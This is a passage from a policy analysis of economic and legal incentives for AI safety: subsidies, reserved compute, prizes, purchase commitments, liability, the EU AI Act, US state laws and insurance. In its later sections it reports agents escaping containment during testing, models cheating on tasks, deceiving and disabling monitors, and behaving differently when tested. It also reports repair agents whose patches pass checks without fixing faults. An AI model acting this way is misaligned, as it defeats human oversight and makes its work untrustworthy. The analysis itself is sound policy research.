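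A general subsidy can even widen the gap between profitable and protective skills. In the earlier example, each unit of improvement in coding earned a developer four times as much as one in forecasting. If *v* is the income from each unit of improvement, *x* the amount of computing power and *c* its price, the developer's profit is *v*√*x* − *cx*, which is highest when *x* = *v*²/(4*c*²).

| Price of computing power | Improvement in coding | Improvement in forecasting |
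|---|---|---|
| Full price for both | 2 | 0.5 |
| Half price for both | 4 | 1 |
| Half price for forecasting only | 2 | 1 |

If the price of computing is halved for both skills, coding still advances four times as far as forecasting, and the absolute gap between them doubles. Subsidising forecasting alone would help it just as much and cost the government far less.

### When does cheaper computing increase safety?

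Cheap computing power could help developers make their models safer, but it could also help them race. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance improves a developer's chance of winning the race, while better safety reduces the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone. For each developer,

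performance = B × (computing for performance)^β

safety = A × (computing for safety)^α / performance^θ

Safety here means the odds of avoiding disaster, so a value of 4 means odds of four to one, or an 80% chance. A and B measure how productive the developer is, and α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to more computing power. θ is the safety tax, the extra cost or lost performance a developer accepts to make a system safer. When θ is high, a more capable model needs much more safety work to stay equally safe.

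If the developers are identical, cheaper computing makes disaster less likely only when

θ < α/β

Suppose a price cut leads two developers to each double the computing power they use for both purposes. Each one's safety then changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). The table sets α and β to one half, so safety rises if θ is below 1 and falls if it is above 1. Before the price cut, each developer has an 80% chance of avoiding disaster.

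| θ | Change in the odds | Each developer's chance of avoiding disaster | Chance that both avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.19 | 83% | 68% |
| 1 | × 1 | 80% | 64% |
| 1.5 | × 0.84 | 77% | 59% |

In the last row, both developers use twice as much computing power for safety and still become more dangerous. The subsidy improves both developers' performance by 41%, so it speeds up the race without helping either gain on the other.

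The value of θ probably depends on the danger. Jensen and colleagues point out that people are unlikely to buy a self-driving car that performs well but isn't safe, so the safety tax there may be small or even negative. It could be much larger for disasters that customers don't notice in advance, such as losing control of a very capable model.

A small subsidy to a single developer reduces safety unless θ is low. A very large one makes disaster very unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer is free to be careful. This assumes that the prize for winning is fixed. A developer that wanted ever more capable AI for its own sake might not slow down.

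Subsidising the more careful developer reliably improves safety only if its rival thinks safety is far easier than it is and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. When a developer is only somewhat more careful than its rival, subsidising it often reduces safety. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by computer for many combinations of parameter values, but did not prove them mathematically.

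The model gives some reason to worry about the gigafactories. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU wants them to provide enough computing power to train frontier models without relying on the United States. In the model, when the safety tax is high, helping a weaker developer catch up increases the pressure on both to cut corners on safety. A government could reduce this danger by offering cheap computing only to developers that accept a safety standard, which Jensen and colleagues suggest for further study.

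### Reserving computing power for safety

Other proposals would reserve a share of computing power or research budgets for safety. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to keeping superintelligence under control. It disbanded the team doing this work less than a year later, and Jan Leike, the team's former co-leader, said it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

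*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking computing power for safety research from customers with taking it from capability research. In Gan's main scenario, a developer uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. As in Gan's race model, development at full speed takes 18 months and carries an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe. A regulator wants to lower that risk without reducing the value of customers' services over the period by more than 11.5% or delaying any milestone by more than a year.

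Safety knowledge, *S*, grows each month by

0.086 × (½ + ½√(*s*/5%))

where *s* is the share of computing power used for safety research. The danger at each moment is multiplied by e^(−*S*). If customers' share falls to 35.2%, the safety share can rise to 14.8%, and knowledge grows 36% faster. After 18 months, it has reduced the danger to 12% of what it would be with no such knowledge, instead of 21%. The chance of catastrophe over the whole period falls from 75% to 58%. If the developer does more of the safety research early, the chance falls to 51% at the same cost to customers, because early knowledge reduces all the later danger.

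Taking a little more computing power from capability research would reduce the danger about 25% more than taking the same amount from customers, since slower progress gives safety researchers more time. But customers would wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research would eventually free. In the main scenario, the computing power should come only from customers if they could use more than 63.5% of the total once capability research ends. Otherwise, some should come from capability research too.

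The answer also depends on how developers use their computing power now. If capability research takes more than 64% of it, diverting computing power from research sacrifices less value than diverting it from customers, however much customers could use later. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 didn't go to serving paying customers. That points towards slowing capability research, though the 73% also includes free users and internal use. The result is sensitive to Gan's assumption about how much customers value extra computing power.

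Gan takes the total amount of computing power as given, so the model can't show whether a subsidy would help. It also concerns safety research, not skills such as forecasting or negotiation.

Regulators would have trouble enforcing a reserved share at a private company, because safety research and capability research can look alike and one can advance the other. In Gan's calculations, not knowing whether safety research also speeds up capabilities can add 5.9 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. If safety research doesn't speed up capabilities, not knowing how well it works adds at most 0.15 percentage points.

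Governments can reserve time on public computers more easily. Britain already does something similar by giving its AI Security Institute priority. If European governments bought a third of the time on the completed gigafactories and reserved a tenth of that for safety, safety researchers would have the equivalent of 20,000 chips. That is about two-thirds of what Anthropic would use for safety research at its 6% share from July. Part of the time could go to training models to make forecasts or find errors, if the rules required it.

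### An allied public project

Governments could also build frontier AI themselves. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between companies, the United States and its allies to train frontier models in highly secure facilities. The partnership would begin with a pilot, grow if the pilot went well and eventually absorb other frontier projects. Countries would join partly to get access to advanced chips. Belfield argues that such a project could be safer, more legitimate and harder to misuse than one run by a large company or a single country.

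A project that had absorbed its competitors would have less need to please customers, so it could train MacAskill's protective skills first. But its members would have to want that, and governments may care more about military or economic advantage, as the Pentagon's contracts suggest. Until the project absorbed other developers, it would also be one more competitor, and in the simplified race described earlier, even a very cautious public project barely reduced the risk. Once it had absorbed them, a few governments would control the most powerful AI with no rival developer to check them. Countries outside the alliance might respond by racing harder, and Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until the last phase.

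Belfield's case also assumes that progress will continue to depend mainly on computing power. Belfield envisages a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, which would put frontier AI beyond the reach of almost every company. Belfield accepts that the plan would be much less compelling if better methods mattered more, and Kaplan's account of Anthropic's recent progress suggests that they do. If a company can reach the frontier with modest training runs, governments will find it harder to bring every developer into one project by controlling chips. Anthropic's $895.4 billion of commitments suggest that staying at the frontier is still extremely expensive, so controlling chips would give governments some influence. However, Belfield expects the new institutions to take years or decades to build.

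## Could governments or donors pay directly for safety-relevant skills?

A government can pay whoever builds the skills it wants, even if it can't bring every developer into one project. In the note from Forethought, MacAskill suggests grants or subsidies, prizes, advance market commitments, or building the skills directly within an international project. An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy a product that does not yet exist, at a set price, if it meets a stated standard. MacAskill thinks technical benchmarks could serve as the standard, and expects companies to accept this approach more readily than a ban on frontier research.

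Each of the first three raises what a developer earns from a neglected skill. In the square-root calculation, doubling those earnings quadrupled spending on the skill. The three differ in who loses money when an attempt fails.

| Instrument | When the funder pays | Who loses if the attempt fails |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Before the work | The funder |
| Prize | After someone wins | Everyone who tried |
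| Advance market commitment | As people use the product | The developer, even if the product works but nobody wants it |
| Building the skill directly | Throughout | The government |

Suppose a project costs $10 million and has a one-in-four chance of success. A funder that gives grants to such projects spends an average of $40 million per success. A prize would also have to be about $40 million to tempt a company into trying. But if the company privately knows that its chance is only one in twenty, it will still accept the grant but won't compete for the prize. Prizes therefore help when developers know more than funders about what will work, but they help less when the best team can't afford to work for years before being paid.

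Grants also suit basic research, which benefits many people besides those who pay for it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a 2025 analysis of frontier AI, argues that companies therefore probably do too little exploratory safety research, and that public grants remain essential. The sums are small so far. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) estimates that philanthropists give about one dollar to AI safety and security research for every $400 that goes into advancing capabilities.

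A few funders support the protective skills on MacAskill's and Forethought's lists. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme that looks for ways to check AI systems' plans with mathematical proofs. In 2025 the Future of Life Foundation paid fellows to spend 12 weeks building AI tools for human reasoning. The forecasting site Metaculus began a series of tournaments for AI forecasters in 2024, with $30,000 in prizes each quarter. Prizes of that size are enough to interest a programmer who builds a forecasting tool on top of an existing model, but too small to influence how a company trains its next model.

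### A promise to buy vaccines

Economists first proposed advance market commitments for diseases such as malaria, which mostly affect people who can't pay much for a vaccine. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, describe a further problem. A company pays for research and a factory before it negotiates a price, and buyers can then push the price down towards the cost of making another dose. A company that expects this will build too small a factory, or none. A binding promise made in advance reduces that risk.

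In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. The program opened in 2009 under Gavi, which helps poorer countries buy vaccines. Manufacturers had to sign a ten-year contract and charge no more than $3.50 a dose. Planners expected countries to need 200 million doses a year, and a manufacturer that agreed to supply a given percentage of those doses got the same percentage of the fund.

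GSK and Pfizer each initially promised 30 million doses a year, or 15% of the total, so each could collect $225 million from the fund. The fund paid this as an extra $3.50 on early doses, which brought the price to $7, according to *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), from the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières. At that rate, $225 million would cover about 64 million of the 300 million doses in each contract. Tying the fund to capacity was important because a lone supplier paid only by the dose could have kept its factory small and still collected all the money, but more slowly.

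By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccine, and manufacturers were supplying more than 160 million doses a year. Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccine saved 700,000 lives. Chen et al. (2024) more cautiously estimate that it could prevent about 697,000 deaths in 112 countries over the whole period from 2000 to 2030.

It is less clear how much of this the promise caused. MSF points out that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000, and that poor countries lacked it because of its price. Gavi's final evaluation found no evidence that the scheme sped up research on the vaccines already in development. It did find that supply and uptake rose, and that manufacturers introduced multi-dose vials, which lowered costs.

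The rotavirus vaccine offers a rough comparison, because Gavi supported purchases of it over a similar period without such a promise. In Gavi's countries, coverage of the pneumococcal vaccine caught up with the global rate almost five years faster than coverage of the rotavirus vaccine did. Kremer and colleagues calculate that 67 million fewer babies would have received the pneumococcal vaccine at the slower pace. The three economists helped design the scheme, but they acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without it. Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation* also credits other efforts, including an earlier recommendation from the World Health Organization.

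The price was also controversial. MSF objects that 82% of the fund went to Pfizer and GSK, and that shortages between 2012 and 2014 still delayed the vaccine in 23 countries. Both companies later kept supplying the vaccine at $2.90, so Kremer and colleagues accept that at least one would probably have taken less from the start. But they calculate that offering $2 would have been worse if it created even a 4% risk that the companies would refuse, because so many lives depended on their taking part.

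The vaccine scheme succeeded most clearly at getting companies to produce more of something they largely knew how to make. That is less useful for an AI skill, because a developer can copy a trained model at almost no cost and needs only more chips to serve more people. The harder problem is getting someone to train the skill in the first place, and the scheme provides little evidence that a promise to pay would do that.

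### The AI Cyber Challenge

The nearest AI example is a contest that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health. Teams had to build systems that could find and repair security flaws in free software without human help. DARPA (2024) announced $29.5 million in total prizes and required finalists to release their systems to the public. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* reports that the agency committed $20 million to the prizes and to getting the winning technology into use.

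Seven of the original 42 teams reached the final, where their systems ran by themselves for about 143 hours. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real software, writing most of them by hand so that language models couldn't have seen them in training. The scoring reflected the time a system would save a programmer (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026, *SoK*). Repairing a flaw earned up to six points, and proving it existed earned up to two. Points fell by half as the deadline approached, and a system that was wrong half the time on a challenge lost 6% of its score for that challenge.

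The teams found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and repaired 11, though Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 found and 12 repaired. Each successful task cost about $152 in computing and model use. Running the systems cost $359,000 in total, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, so the prizes cost more than 80 times as much. Neither figure includes the teams' two years of work.

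Frontier developers supported the contest but didn't compete. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits to the finalists, who spent about 94% of their language-model budgets on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Only one finalist fine-tuned its own model, which helped find relevant code. The others built software around existing models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that applied standard techniques without breaking down would have finished in the top three. The prizes therefore paid mostly for good engineering rather than new model skills.

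The contest may have had an indirect influence on training. *Building AI for cyber defenders* (Anthropic, 2025) cites it among the reasons the company assigned a small research team to make Claude better at finding and repairing flaws. The team deliberately avoided work that clearly favoured attackers, such as writing malware. The resulting model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 76.5% of the problems on a security test when given ten attempts at each, twice the rate of a model from seven months earlier. But Anthropic might well have done the same work without the contest, because it was also responding to criminals who were already misusing Claude, and security companies were potential customers.

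Zhang and colleagues also found a weakness in automatic scoring. They gave the planted flaws to two general repair agents and had experts read every repair that passed the automated checks. The experts rejected 38% of one agent's repairs and 46% of the other's. Some of the rejected repairs stopped the program from crashing without fixing the fault. A buyer that pays whenever a model passes a test could therefore pay for a lot of bad work.

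### A promise to buy better forecasts

Suppose a government promises to pay for a model that forecasts better than a panel of skilled people. The test has 2,000 yes-or-no questions about events in the coming year, such as elections, epidemics and advances in AI. The government uses the squared-distance scoring described earlier and pays only if the model's average penalty is at least 0.01 lower than the panel's, the same gap as in that example.

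The government shouldn't set a fixed target score instead, because scores depend on how predictable the events are. Even a perfect forecaster would average a penalty of 0.25 on coin tosses, but only about 0.05 on events with a 95% chance of happening.

Companies could still try to game the test in several ways:

- **Entering many times.** Suppose a company enters 100 versions of a model that is no better than the panel, and each has independent luck. On a test with 340 questions, the luckiest version would beat the panel by about 0.012 and win the money. With 2,000 questions its lead would be only about 0.005. The government should also limit each company to one entry.
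- **Gambling.** A company whose model is slightly too weak could make its forecasts more extreme. This worsens the average score but improves the chance of a lucky win. A payment that rises gradually with the score would reduce the temptation.
- **Copying.** A model could repeat the odds from a prediction market. The test should include questions that no market covers, and the panel and the model should answer on the same day.
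- **Influencing events.** OpenAI shouldn't be able to win money by forecasting its own release dates.

Nobody can leak the answers, because the events haven't happened yet. But a company that saw the questions could research them and train its model on the findings. To prevent this, several institutions could each write some of the questions, and an independent operator could run a fixed copy of the model on isolated computers, with a saved collection of that day's news. The government would publish a digital fingerprint of the full list beforehand, so outsiders could later confirm that nobody had changed it. Each question would be used only once.

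This would make cheating difficult, but a one-year test can't show whether a model forecasts well ten years ahead. A model could also pass and still be of little use to officials. The government could therefore borrow two features from the vaccine scheme. It could pay the developer as public agencies use the model, with each agency covering a small part of the cost, so that little money goes to a model nobody wants. It could also require the developer to keep the price close to the computing cost.

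The promised payment would have to be large to influence a frontier developer. The table is based on a one-in-four chance that a developer collects the money and a cost of $4,400 per practice task, including computing. The last column shows how many tasks the developer could buy and still break even on average.

| Promise | Share of Claude Code's estimated annualised revenue | Time in which Anthropic earned as much in October 2026 | Practice tasks |
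|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.007% | 7 minutes | 57 |
| $29.5 million (all AI Cyber Challenge prizes) | 0.2% | 3 hours | 1,700 |
| $260 million | 1.7% | 28 hours | 15,000 |
| $1.5 billion (the vaccine fund) | 10% | 7 days | 85,000 |

Prizes as large as those in the AI Cyber Challenge would justify buying almost as many tasks as Mercor used to improve Alibaba's model. But breaking even isn't enough for a developer that could use the same staff and chips to earn a profit elsewhere. If each dollar spent on coding brings in three, a developer would want $780 million in prize money before buying 15,000 forecasting tasks. That is about 5% of Claude Code's annualised revenue. The government would owe nothing if every model failed.

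Smaller companies would respond to much less money. A start-up could adapt an open-weight model for a few million dollars, much as the Cyber Challenge teams built on models they hadn't trained. The government might get a good forecasting tool cheaply, but frontier developers would have no new reason to change what they train.

### Could a prize make the race more dangerous?

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* finds that a larger prize for leading the AI market makes catastrophe more likely. The prize consists of commercial rewards, not government money. In the main scenario, it makes up half of what the companies together stand to gain, and the other half doesn't depend on who wins.

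| Prize's share of the total gain | Computing power used for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8% | 49% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 75% | 95% | 81% |

Gan assumed the 75%, so the direction of the change is more informative than the exact figures. The danger also depends on how much a head start helps. If a head start were half as decisive as in the main scenario, the chance of catastrophe would again be 49%.

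A forecasting prize of a few hundred million dollars would add very little to commercial rewards that could be worth hundreds of billions. A much larger prize could be risky if the easiest way to win it were to build a more capable general model, since it would then further reward the race to build such models. The government could reduce this risk by rewarding developers only when their models forecast better than others of similar general ability.

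A government could also pay every developer that meets the standard, with no bonus for being first. In Gan's model, companies slow down dramatically when arriving early doesn't improve their chance of winning. But Kremer and colleagues warn that when a product is still far from ready, sharing the money with later entrants weakens the incentive to develop it first. A government would have to weigh these two concerns for each skill. It could probably split the money among several developers for forecasting, which models can already do to some extent, but it might have to offer most of the money to whoever first builds a treaty inspector that both sides would trust.

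Requiring winners to publish their methods, as DARPA did, might also help. If every company published its advances in capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would all slow to the pace that is best for them as a group. Real companies would keep some work private, and published methods would also reach foreign competitors, which the model leaves out. For some protective skills, reaching foreign competitors could be an advantage. MacAskill points out that a country benefits when its rivals also have AI that is good at finding agreements both sides would accept.

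## Do liability and regulation create demand for controllable, auditable AI?

Liability and regulation raise the cost of selling AI that harms people, whereas prizes and purchase commitments raise what developers earn from protective capabilities. If a developer must compensate third parties its agents harm, it has a financial reason to build agents that people can stop, correct and audit. In Tsoy's model, travel agencies buy too little safety unless the law makes them pay for harm to third parties.

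Legal pressure encourages developers to build only some protective skills. A court can make a developer pay for break-ins by its AI agents, but not for failing to train an AI that is good at forecasting or negotiating treaties.

### What a developer expects to pay

Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance that a developer's agents will do $10 billion of damage to people who aren't its customers. For $20 million a year, the developer could train the agents to ask before taking risky steps, and keep records that help staff catch mistakes early. If this halves the chance, it prevents $100 million of expected damage a year. But the developer's own saving is only

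(cut in the chance) × (damages it can pay) × (chance that victims win) / (1 + *r*)^*t*

Here *r* is the yearly return the company can earn on its money and *t* is the number of years before it pays. Each row of the table adds another obstacle to those above it.

| Obstacle | Developer's expected saving |
|---|---|
| None | $100 million |
| It can pay only $3 billion before going bankrupt | $30 million |
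| Victims win only half the time | $15 million |
| It pays six years later and *r* is 10% | $8.5 million |

By the third row, the developer saves money by leaving its agents as they are.

Courts sometimes award extra damages in the cases victims win to make up for the cases they lose. That wouldn't help here, because the company has already run out of money, which lawyers call being judgment-proof. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that limited assets can also encourage care, because a company facing bankruptcy pays for precautions partly with money its victims would otherwise have received, but this effect matters little when disasters are rare.

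### Proving who caused the harm

AI agents make it harder for victims to show who is responsible for a harm. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several more agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents, the user never asked for the copying, and the developer can say it sold a general-purpose tool.

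Mukherjee and Chang want courts to examine how an AI system pursued its goal, what it could predict and which safeguards it had. If courts treated those safeguards as evidence of reasonable care, developers would have more reason to build ones they could demonstrate in court.

However, the same records could show that a developer ignored warnings, so a company that expects lawsuits may prefer to keep fewer records. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive weakens that incentive. It covers products put on the market after December 8, 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. Injured people don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If the company won't disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove and the victim's account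 is likely to be true. A developer that can't explain what its system did will struggle to rebut these presumptions.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, mainly for injuries, damaged property and lost personal data. If an AI agent broke into a company's computers, the company would have to claim under another law. The EU dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

### What the EU AI Act requires

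Companies must follow the AI Act's rules whether or not anyone is harmed. The strictest apply to high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. For remote biometric identification, the records must include when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand a system's limits, override its decisions and stop it.

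Neither article applies yet:

| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 |
| Enforcement of those duties | August 2, 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and lending | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2, 2028 |

The EU postponed the last two dates in July 2026. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national governments. The European Parliament's *AI Act* reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published their first standard, on quality management, in October 2026.

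General-purpose models face separate rules. Developers of the most capable ones must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Under the Act, a model is presumed to belong to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can now inspect models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer with $50 billion in revenue could therefore owe up to $1.5 billion. A spokesman said in September that the Commission can also recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

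The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It is asking model developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic have received such requests since their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

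The Act may not cover these break-ins, because they happened during tests and lawyers argue that its research exemption covers testing. The European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, according to Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026).

The high-risk rules put only indirect pressure on frontier developers, because most of the duties fall on the company that builds a hiring or lending tool. That company may then look for a model whose actions it can record and control.

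### California and New York

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advised the state's governor to "trust but verify", through public information, outside evaluations, reports of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, adopts much of this but doesn't require outside audits.

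California's SB 53 requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to follow what they publish. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than 11 minutes of OpenAI's revenue. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

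California's law defines a frontier model as one that takes more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below that level. The company is still covered if even one of its models crossed it, but it doesn't have to publish the law's release reports for the others. Bommasani and colleagues had argued that lawmakers should be able to change both the number and what it measures. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it should cover more of these models.

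### Federal controls and promises

The US federal government has relied more on executive power and voluntary promises. In June 2026 an executive order proposed a voluntary framework, explicitly not a licensing requirement, for giving officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which didn't return until July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice.

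Anthropic earned about $2.4 billion every 19 days at its average rate for that quarter. If the withdrawal cost it a tenth of those sales, it lost $240 million, far more than a typical fine under the state laws. Developers therefore have a strong reason to satisfy officials before a release. But The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to disclose information about its testing framework, so outsiders can't tell whether it rewards controllable models.

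On December 3 the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would hire outside safety auditors by December 31 (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The deadline for hiring auditors therefore comes before the deadline for agreeing on minimum standards.

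Auditors need records, so these promises could increase demand for auditable systems. But the agreement behind the promises is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Companies that choose their own auditors may also prefer lenient ones.

### California's case against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which the state called "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state accuses OpenAI of misleading people about safety and creating a public nuisance. It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*).

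California is seeking $2,500 per proven violation of its Unfair Competition Law from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $400,000, or about four minutes of OpenAI's revenue. But courts can count violations in other ways. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, based on roughly 240,000 violations at $1,250 each.

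A court order could matter more than the penalties. California wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the alleged violations. Its complaint covers the models' behaviour as well as their containment, alleging that they "fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks" and try to deceive the systems that monitor them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge and that it has already strengthened its safeguards. If California wins, the court could require better training, or only better isolation and more honest reports.

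### Cases over harm to chatbot users

Other cases concern alleged harm to chatbot users. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. They blamed the design of GPT-4o, the model OpenAI had made too flattering that April. OpenAI denied responsibility and said the chatbot had repeatedly urged him to seek help.

Florida later filed what it calls the first state-led lawsuit against OpenAI. The suit accuses the company and Sam Altman of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while hiding serious risks (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

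A lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI tested whether product liability law applies to chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to proceed with product liability claims over her son's death. Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle in January 2026. Settlements can make companies more careful, but they leave other developers unsure what a court would have required.

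### Can insurers do some of the regulating?

A company that passes its losses to an insurer has less reason to prevent them, a problem economists call moral hazard. But an insurer can also inspect its customers and charge careless ones more or refuse to cover them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines when the benefit of these measures outweighs the harm from moral hazard.

Suppose the law required the developer in the earlier example to insure against the full $10 billion. Safer agents would then save the insurer about $28 million a year, even though victims win only half their cases and payment comes six years later. If the insurer passed on this saving as a lower premium, the developer would be willing to spend the $20 million. But if the insurer couldn't tell safe agents from dangerous ones, safer agents wouldn't lower the premium, and the developer would have less reason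 to invest in safety than it had without insurance. Insurance therefore encourages safety best when insurers can audit the AI, and it gives them a reason to demand auditable AI.

Evidence from other industries is encouraging. The article cites economist Judson Boomhower's research on oil and gas drilling in Texas. After the state began requiring producers to buy bonds to cover environmental damage, about 6% of them left the market, mostly small ones with poor environmental records, and pollution outcomes improved. Car insurers have also jointly funded an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes.

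The article argues that insurance will probably help least when products injure customers, who already push companies to be careful, and that it has more potential to help with rare disasters that hurt outsiders. One example is a model that escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes. OpenAI's agents did something similar the following summer.

The article proposes requiring the few leading developers to insure against catastrophes through one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. Each developer would then have a stake in the others' safety. The law would also bar a developer from using an insurer that it owns alone, since no outsider would have money at risk. The author, Cristian Trout, works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though it did not fund the research. The article doesn't estimate how much harm such insurance would prevent.

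The insurance market was far from this at the end of 2025. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, 3% of the $10 billion in the example. Several large American insurers were seeking permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Specialist insurers had begun selling cover for narrower failures, such as a chatbot that performs worse than promised.

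### Does compliance change what models learn?

Companies can meet many of these rules without changing how they train a model. For example, a separate program can record an agent's actions.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and errors miss many of the failures that matter when people and AI work together, such as confusion over who was supposed to check a decision. A model that reliably reported what it had done and what it had left to a person could help reveal these failures, and developers would probably have to train models to do this.

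The EU's new ban on systems that make sexual images without consent leaves developers a lot of choice in how to comply. Its list of possible safeguards includes cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filters, usage restrictions and ways to report abuse. The ban explicitly allows developers to keep building the underlying ability to generate images. A company can therefore choose the cheapest combination of safeguards that works well enough.

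A developer can update a filter within days of discovering a new kind of misuse, without retraining the model. In November, Anthropic chose to hold back new frontier models until its classifiers improved. But filters and other external controls may fail when a model works against them. According to Boone, California's complaint cites OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A developer facing that problem needs a model that doesn't try to evade control.

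After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced more isolated testing environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring, Xinhua reports. These measures don't change what a model learns.

After the lawsuit over the teenager's death, OpenAI introduced parental controls and updated ChatGPT's default model. In October 2025 it said that more than 170 mental health experts had helped with the update, and that unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations had fallen by 65–80%. A filter can block a dangerous answer but can't make a chatbot respond well to someone in distress. Character.AI took the simpler step of barring users under 18 from open-ended chats.

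The lawsuit probably contributed to OpenAI's training changes, but the company was also under pressure from California's attorney general. He had raised concerns with Altman about children and said he was "encouraged" by the company's response, according to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

Rules that depend on testing can also fail because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A model could pass an inspection and behave differently afterwards. If regulators also examined records of real use, developers would have a better reason to train models that behave well outside tests.

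### Do the rules favour large companies?

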